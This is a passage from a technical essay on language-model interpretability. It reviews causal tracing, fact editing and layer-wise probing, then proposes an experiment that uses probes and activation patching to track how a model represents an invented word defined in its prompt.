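They then tried to change a fact by editing one such MLP. Let $k$ be the vector that reaches the MLP's second matrix $W$ at the end of the subject's name, and $v$ an output that makes the model give a new answer. The edited matrix is

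$$
W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}
$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$, estimated from ordinary text, limits the effect on other inputs. Without $C$, the change has the same form as the patch that can replace a definition in the prompt, except that it is permanent. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had located the facts.

Hase and colleagues undermined that argument by showing that tracing results are almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. They also tried other kinds of edits, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. For one kind, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

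This makes sense because a restored hidden state also contains what earlier layers added. Restoring MLP outputs narrows down the source more, but those outputs also depend on earlier layers. An edit can work at any layer that can still add a strong enough signal before later attention heads read the subject's hidden state.

Later work has found further problems with tracing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* shows that the way researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the effect can change which components seem important. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that tracing one component or layer at a time misses interactions. If two layers can each supply the same fact, disabling only one has no effect because the other still supplies it, so researchers must disable both to see that they matter.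 Yan and colleagues developed a faster way to search for influential groups of components. In GPT-2 Small, they found pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLPs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, but these pairs came from tests of gender bias, so they don't establish where a model stores facts.

Yan and colleagues also cite work by Chen and others (2026) in which editing guided by tracing could rival fine-tuning. That would make tracing useful in practice, but it doesn't answer Hase and colleagues' objection. Answering it would require showing that edits in the layers tracing selects work better than equally careful edits in other layers.

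Edits also affect facts other than the one they target. Rizwan and colleagues edited facts with a newer method, AlphaEdit, then tested the model on unrelated facts. Its top prediction changed for 56.6% of prompts worded much like the edited one and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently. The same weights evidently contribute to many facts, so even a successful edit doesn't show that a layer stores one fact separately from the others. Facts also seem to depend more on attention in Qwen models than in GPT-type models.

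### Whether layers have their own kinds of knowledge

The evidence that particular layers do particular jobs is strongest for a model's first and last layers. The first few combine tokens into words, and the last few turn the hidden state into a prediction. In between, grammar, meaning and facts overlap, and the layer where each is clearest depends on the model, the token position and the test. Even for hidden states, then, "meaning is in layer 20" is too simple. The evidence about where weights store facts is weaker still, because neither tracing nor editing reliably identifies the layer.

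The first layer where a probe can read a property is easier to interpret than the layer where the probe scores highest. If two prompts differ only in one fact and a probe can tell them apart at some position after layer 12, information about that fact must have reached the position by layer 12. A higher score at layer 20 might only mean the same information is easier for the probe to read there. The first readable layer is still only an upper limit on when the information arrived, because it may have been there earlier in a form the probe couldn't use.

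## An experiment on a newly defined word, layer by layer

Most layer-by-layer probing looks for things a model learned in training. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) probed each layer for knowledge that the model could get only from its prompt. This is the closest published work to a layer-by-layer study of "plest", although the prompts supplied facts and passwords instead of word meanings.

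### Four passwords and eighty layers

Ju and colleagues studied Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, mainly in its chat versions. For the most relevant test, they made up four random ten-character passwords for "the president's laptop" and had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting each one. The model read a passage and then the question "What is the password of the president's laptop?" The question was always the same, so any difference between the hidden states at its tokens had to come from the passage. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the passages to identify which of the four passwords a passage had given, and tested it on the rest. The chat models themselves chose the right password 98.25% of the time.

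Accuracy was often too high to show differences between layers, so the researchers measured "usable information":

$$
I_\ell=H(Y)-H(Y\mid h_\ell)
$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the probe's average uncertainty about the password, in bits, when it receives only zeros, and $H(Y\mid h_\ell)$ is its uncertainty when it receives the hidden state after layer $\ell$. With four equally common passwords, the maximum is 2 bits. These are some of the results for the 70B model at the last token of the question:

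| Layers (counted from 0) | Question right after the passage | Five irrelevant passages in between |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.04 | −0.45 |
| 30–34 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.44 |
| 40–44 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 50–54 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Without irrelevant passages, the password starts to be readable about a third of the way up the model and is most readable about two-thirds of the way up. Ju and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text makes the middle layers gradually forget it. But from layer 40 on, the probe reads the password only somewhat less well with the extra text than without it, so the model can't have lost the password. Attention may instead copy it to the last token in a higher layer when there is more text in between. The probes with negative values must also have overfitted their 320 training passages, because a probe that ignored the hidden state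 would score zero. Overfitting is easy with 8,192 numbers in each hidden state.

The researchers also used 50 familiar facts, such as a film director's occupation, with 100 passages supporting each fact and 100 contradicting it. In the lower layers, the version given in the passage was easier for the probes to detect at words that were part of the fact, such as "occupation", than at words such as "What". In higher layers this advantage disappeared, and the probes eventually did better at other tokens. The laptop example showed the same order, with the information first readable at words such as "password". In this study, that word in the question most closely resembles a later use of a defined word.

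The study shows that a probe can track information from the prompt through the layers, but it doesn't answer the main questions about definitions. A password is a string to repeat, with no meaning to combine with anything else. The same four passwords appeared in training and testing, so a probe could succeed by recognising a few characters. Each passage also gave lengthy support for its fact, whereas a definition may state a meaning only once. Ju and colleagues probed only the question, so their results don't cover the first mention or the end of the supporting text. They also didn't intervene on any hidden state.

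### Other work that comes close

A search found no study that follows a word learned from a single definition through a model's layers, and no detailed proposal for one. Existing tests of defined words, including WinoDict and the redefinitions that Goworek and Dubossarsky studied, measure only the model's behaviour.

David and Fomin have the best causal evidence about information stated outright in a prompt. They gave Gemma-31B a new order of the weekdays and asked it about one day. Then, at nine depths, they replaced the hidden state at that day's token with another day's. In the first fifth of the layers, this changed the answer even when they put the vector one token away from the day. By 45% of the way up, the replacement worked only at the day's own token, and by about 70% the answer was settled. A random vector of the same length changed the answer no more often than chance. The researchers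 interpret the shift between 20% and 45% as the stage where the model links the day to its place in the new order. However, they tested the misplaced vector at only two depths. They leave a full sweep to later work, and they don't determine whether attention or MLPs make the link.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used invented words, but their prompts defined word endings. A prompt might say that "-or" means big and "-nak" means many, give a few examples with both kinds of ending, and ask for the form of "wug" that means "big many". Following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the most similar example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six mostly preferred the copied form and eight the correct one. Size did not determine the preference, since Pythia-12B copied and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. The researchers then stopped the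 answer position from attending to particular tokens. In the models that copied, blocking the example's ending affected the answer more than blocking the word "many" in the question. The reverse was true in the models that followed the definitions.

The experiment described from here on is a proposal. Its parts come from published studies, but nobody has run the whole.

### 400 words from 20 categories and 20 features

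The proposal uses nouns because they fall into categories with well-known properties. Ten categories are living things, such as bird, fish and tree, and ten are nonliving, such as tool, vehicle and garment. The 20 features, such as noisy, tiny, fragile and expensive, can go with any category. Pairing each category once with each feature gives 400 definitions, such as "A dorvel is a noisy bird". Because every pairing appears equally often, a probe can't infer a word's feature from its category, or vice versa.

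A researcher can make the new words with the method that Eisenschlos and colleagues used for WinoDict. It produced about 500 words in each of five groups, from the most to the least English-looking, so the researcher could take 80 from each. Repeating the experiment several times with the words assigned to different definitions would cancel out the effect of any meaning their spelling suggests.

The invented words should consist of ordinary tokens, because adding a new token to the model for each word would ruin the experiment. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that the hidden states of different new nouns with untrained embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave the new nouns the embeddings of trained ones. Each invented word should also appear in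 the same form every time so that the tokenizer splits it the same way.

"Plest" is a verb, so it would belong outside this grid, in a smaller set of invented verbs and adjectives. The experiment needs that set because if all the words were nouns, a part-of-speech probe that always predicted "noun" would get a perfect score. The category test excludes the verbs and adjectives, because otherwise recognising that a word is a noun would make its category easier to guess.

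### Two definitions in every prompt

Each prompt defines two words from different categories and then uses one of them in "Maria drew the dorvel and its". A model that has understood the definition should expect "beak" for a bird and "handle" for a tool. Neither word appears in the definitions, so the model can't get the answer by copying. There are four versions:

| Version | Start of the prompt | What a probe should find at the later "dorvel" |
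|---|---|---|
| True | A dorvel is a noisy bird. A trunnick is a fragile tool. | Bird, noisy |
| Swapped | A dorvel is a fragile tool. A trunnick is a noisy bird. | Tool, fragile |
| Missing | A dorvel is something Maria mentioned. A trunnick is something else. | No particular category or feature |
| Synonym | A dorvel is the same as a parrot. A trunnick is the same as a chisel. | Bird |

The true and swapped prompts contain exactly the same words, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting that "bird" occurred. If the prompt defined only "dorvel", that shortcut would be hard to rule out. The state at "the", just before the later "dorvel", could already contain "bird", and the state at "dorvel" might only carry it over. With two definitions, the text up to "the" doesn't determine which of the two words will follow.

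Running the probes on "the" as well would test this directly. Another check, from *Everyone Was Right* (2026), is to predict each hidden state from the previous one with a linear map, $h_t\approx Wh_{t-1}$, and examine the remainder, which is more likely to come from processing the word itself.

The missing version shows how much a probe can predict from the spelling and the final sentence alone. In the synonym version, the prompt never states a category, so the fact that parrots are birds has to come from the model's training. If probes can read "bird" in lower layers with the synonym than with the definition, the most likely reason is that the model needs extra layers to combine "noisy" and "bird". Another possible reason is that a familiar word like "parrot" is easier to copy.

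In David and Fomin's study, smaller models formed only a rough version of the new order or none at all, so the experiment should begin by testing whether each model prefers "beak" in the true version and "handle" in the swapped one. If a model fails this test, its hidden states can't show how a successful model learns a word. The experiment should include at least two model families, because the same process can occur at different depths in different families.

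### Probes trained on familiar words

The researcher puts familiar nouns into the same final sentence, as in "Maria drew the sparrow and its", and trains four linear probes per layer on the state at the noun's last token. The training data contains no invented words, so if the category probe then predicts "bird" at "dorvel", the model represents the new word at least partly the way it represents known birds. The probes also cannot classify the test words correctly by memorising them, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang's control task detects.

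The part-of-speech probe checks that the method works. The word "a" already suggests a noun, so this probe should succeed at every position, including the first mention. The category and feature probes test for what the definition states. The fourth probe tests for whether the thing is alive, which the definition doesn't state but which follows from its category. This probe could easily learn just which categories are living, so it should be trained on some categories and tested on the others.

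The feature probe will probably be the weakest. Familiar words rarely have just one of the 20 features (a hummingbird is tiny and fast), and "fragile" isn't as central to the meaning of any noun as "bird" is to "sparrow". A low score for features would therefore mean little unless the probe did well on familiar words left out of its training.

The researcher applies all four probes in every layer at the first mention, the definition end and the later use. At the definition end, the last token of "a noisy bird" is "bird", so a probe that finds the category there may be reading only that word. The researcher should therefore word half the definitions like "a bird that is noisy" and, in each definition, count only results for the part that doesn't come last. Even then, a good score would show only that the model has combined the phrase, because the probe doesn't test whether the model has linked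 the phrase to "dorvel".

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes running probes in each layer on every word of a story. Doing the same here would show whether the meaning becomes readable a token or two after "dorvel" instead of at the word itself. That study used either the state at a word's last token or the average of all states so far. Only the last-token state is suitable here, because at every token after the definition, the average would include the definition.

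The Patchscopes technique, which needs no training, would be a useful check on the probe's results. In *Patchscopes* (2024), it was significantly more accurate than a probe on six of 12 tasks and about as good on five. It did particularly well in early layers, and nearly all the cases where the probe did better were in later layers. If both methods find a bird at "dorvel", the result is unlikely to depend on the probe's training data.

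### The check at the first mention

The text up to the first "dorvel" is the same in all four versions, and the causal mask keeps the model from using later text, so the probes for category and feature must score at chance there. With 20 categories, chance for the category probe is 5%, or about 20 of the 400 words correct. Random variation would usually put the count between 12 and 28.

If the category probe got 60 right, the researcher would have to find the mistake before looking at anything else. It might be that the spellings give away the category, or that the program reads the wrong token. This check applies only to the word defined first. At the first mention of "trunnick", the model has already read that a dorvel is a bird, and because the two words never share a category, that would slightly change the odds for the category of "trunnick".

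### Patching and blocked attention

The probes alone can't show which route the definition takes to the answer, whether as a fetched meaning, a pointer or a direct reading of its words. To separate these, the researcher also needs to change the hidden states and see what happens to the prediction after "its". For the example, the model's preference is

$$
m=\log P(\text{beak})-\log P(\text{handle})
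$$

and the effect of a patch is the share of the difference between the true and swapped versions that it produces:

$$
\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{true}}-m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{true}}-m_{\text{swapped}}}
$$

An effect of 0 means that the model predicts a bird as strongly as before, and an effect of 1 means that it predicts a tool as strongly as in the swapped version. Busigin and Pinter used a similar measure for assembled words. Patching a word at its later occurrence also has a precedent in *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), which replaced the state at a repeated word with its state from another context. The model then became more likely to continue in the way that fitted that context.

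Two patches on the true version would test whether the state at the later "dorvel" contains the word's meaning or only a pointer to the first word defined. The first patch inserts the state from the swapped version, where "dorvel" is still the first word defined but means a tool. If that state contains the meaning, the model should now expect "handle". If it contains only the pointer, nothing should change, because the first word defined in the true version still means the bird.

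The second patch takes the state from a prompt that gives the same meanings in the opposite order: "A trunnick is a fragile tool. A dorvel is a noisy bird." If the state contains the meaning "bird", the patch should change nothing. If it contains a pointer to the second word defined, the model should predict "handle", because the second word in the true version is "trunnick".

Blocking attention gives independent evidence. As in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the definition stays in the prompt, but chosen tokens can't attend to it. The researcher first blocks the later "dorvel" from the words of both definitions, leaving the first mentions visible, and then separately blocks "and" and "its". Blocking unrelated tokens serves as a control. If a model used only one of the three routes, the results should be:

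| Test | Fetched meaning | Pointer by order of mention | Direct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category probe at the later "dorvel" | Finds the right category | Chance | Chance |
| State from the swapped version | Changes to "handle" | No change | No change |
| State from the reversed order | No change | Changes to "handle" | No change |
| "Dorvel" can't attend to the definitions | Preference weakens | Little change | Little change |
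| "And" and "its" can't attend to the definitions | Little change | Preference weakens | Preference weakens |

A probe at chance would not mean the experiment had failed. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traced how Gemma-9B answers questions about objects in boxes after two boxes have been swapped. In 300 examples, information about the object went directly from its first mention in the prompt to the final prediction, in later layers, without passing through the box's label. Information from a definition could bypass the defined word in the same way, so a probe on the word could score at chance even if the model used the definition.

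The experiment should repeat the patches in every layer. A patch in a very low layer will have no effect on any route, because "dorvel" hasn't yet received anything from the definition. A patch in a very high layer will also have no effect, because "and" and "its" have already received the information they use from "dorvel". Patches in the layers in between show when the meaning or pointer reaches "dorvel" and when the model passes it on.

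### How large a difference has to be

If the category probe gets 60% of the 400 words right at the later use, the standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{400}}\approx0.024
$$

or 2.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy probably lies between about 55% and 65%. This is far above 5%, but 5% is the wrong comparison here. Each prompt mentions two categories, and a probe that detected both and picked one at random would be right 50% of the time without any link between word and definition. A score of 60% is four standard errors above that, which is still good evidence of a link. Half the prompts should define the target word second, so that always choosing the latest category would also give only 50%.

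This standard error assumes that the 400 results are independent, but they aren't quite, because each category appears 20 times. The problem is worst for the inherited property, where all 20 words in a category have the same answer. If the probe were always right or always wrong about a whole category, there would in effect be only 20 results, and the standard error at 60% would be 11 points instead of 2.4. The uncertainty should therefore be estimated by resampling whole categories and features.

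Comparisons between versions can be more precise because they use the same words. Suppose the probe scores 60% with synonyms and 54% with definitions. Treated as separate samples, these scores differ by 6 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is inconclusive. But if the outcome differs for only 60 words, and the probe gets 42 of them right only with the synonym and 18 only with the definition, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.9 points and the gap is fairly clear.

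Another problem is that picking the best layer inflates the score. Gemma-31B has 60 layers, and at the first mention each would score 5% on average. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 60 would score about 7.5%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would always make a positive result more likely. One way to avoid this is to choose one layer for each probe and position using a separate set of 200 invented words, with other wordings, and then test only those layers on the 400 main words. The full curve across the layers is still worth showing as a description. Rodriguez and colleagues took a similar precaution by using some prompts to learn which part of the hidden state to swap and others to measure the effect.

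### Results that would stay ambiguous

Suppose the model expects "beak" after a true definition, but the category probe scores at chance at the later "dorvel". This result fits a pointer or direct reading, but it would also occur if the state at "dorvel" contained the meaning in a different form from the one at "sparrow". A second probe, trained on other invented words and their definitions, could detect such a form, though it would be more likely to pick up the wording of the definitions. If this probe also failed but the patch from the swapped version changed the answer, the meaning would be there in a form that neither probe could detect.

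The opposite result, in which the category is readable but the patch has no effect, would be just as hard to interpret. The model might retrieve the meaning at "dorvel" but not use it, which Lepori and colleagues call an inert representation. Or it might use the meaning but also have another source for it, so that replacing one state isn't enough to change the output. The second possibility is realistic, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes the retrieval of known facts as redundant and distributed. Patching "dorvel" while blocking "and" and "its" from the definitions would remove the most likely other source. If the patch still had no effect, the meaning at "dorvel" would probably be inert.

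The table also covers only pointers to a definition's place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models sometimes refer to an earlier item by the word itself instead. A pointer to "dorvel" by name would be the same in all the prompts, so neither patch would reveal it, and the results would look like direct reading. The experiment could then show that the model didn't fetch the meaning at "dorvel", but not which of the other two routes it used. This may be rare with only two definitions, since models relied most on position at the beginning and end of a list.

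Mixed results are perhaps the most likely. If the patch from the swapped version had an average effect of 0.4, the model might use a fetched meaning for some words and look up the definition for others, or combine both for every word. The 400 separate effects could help distinguish these possibilities. Two clusters near 0 and 1 would suggest that the model uses different routes for different words, while a single cluster around 0.4 would suggest that it combines them.
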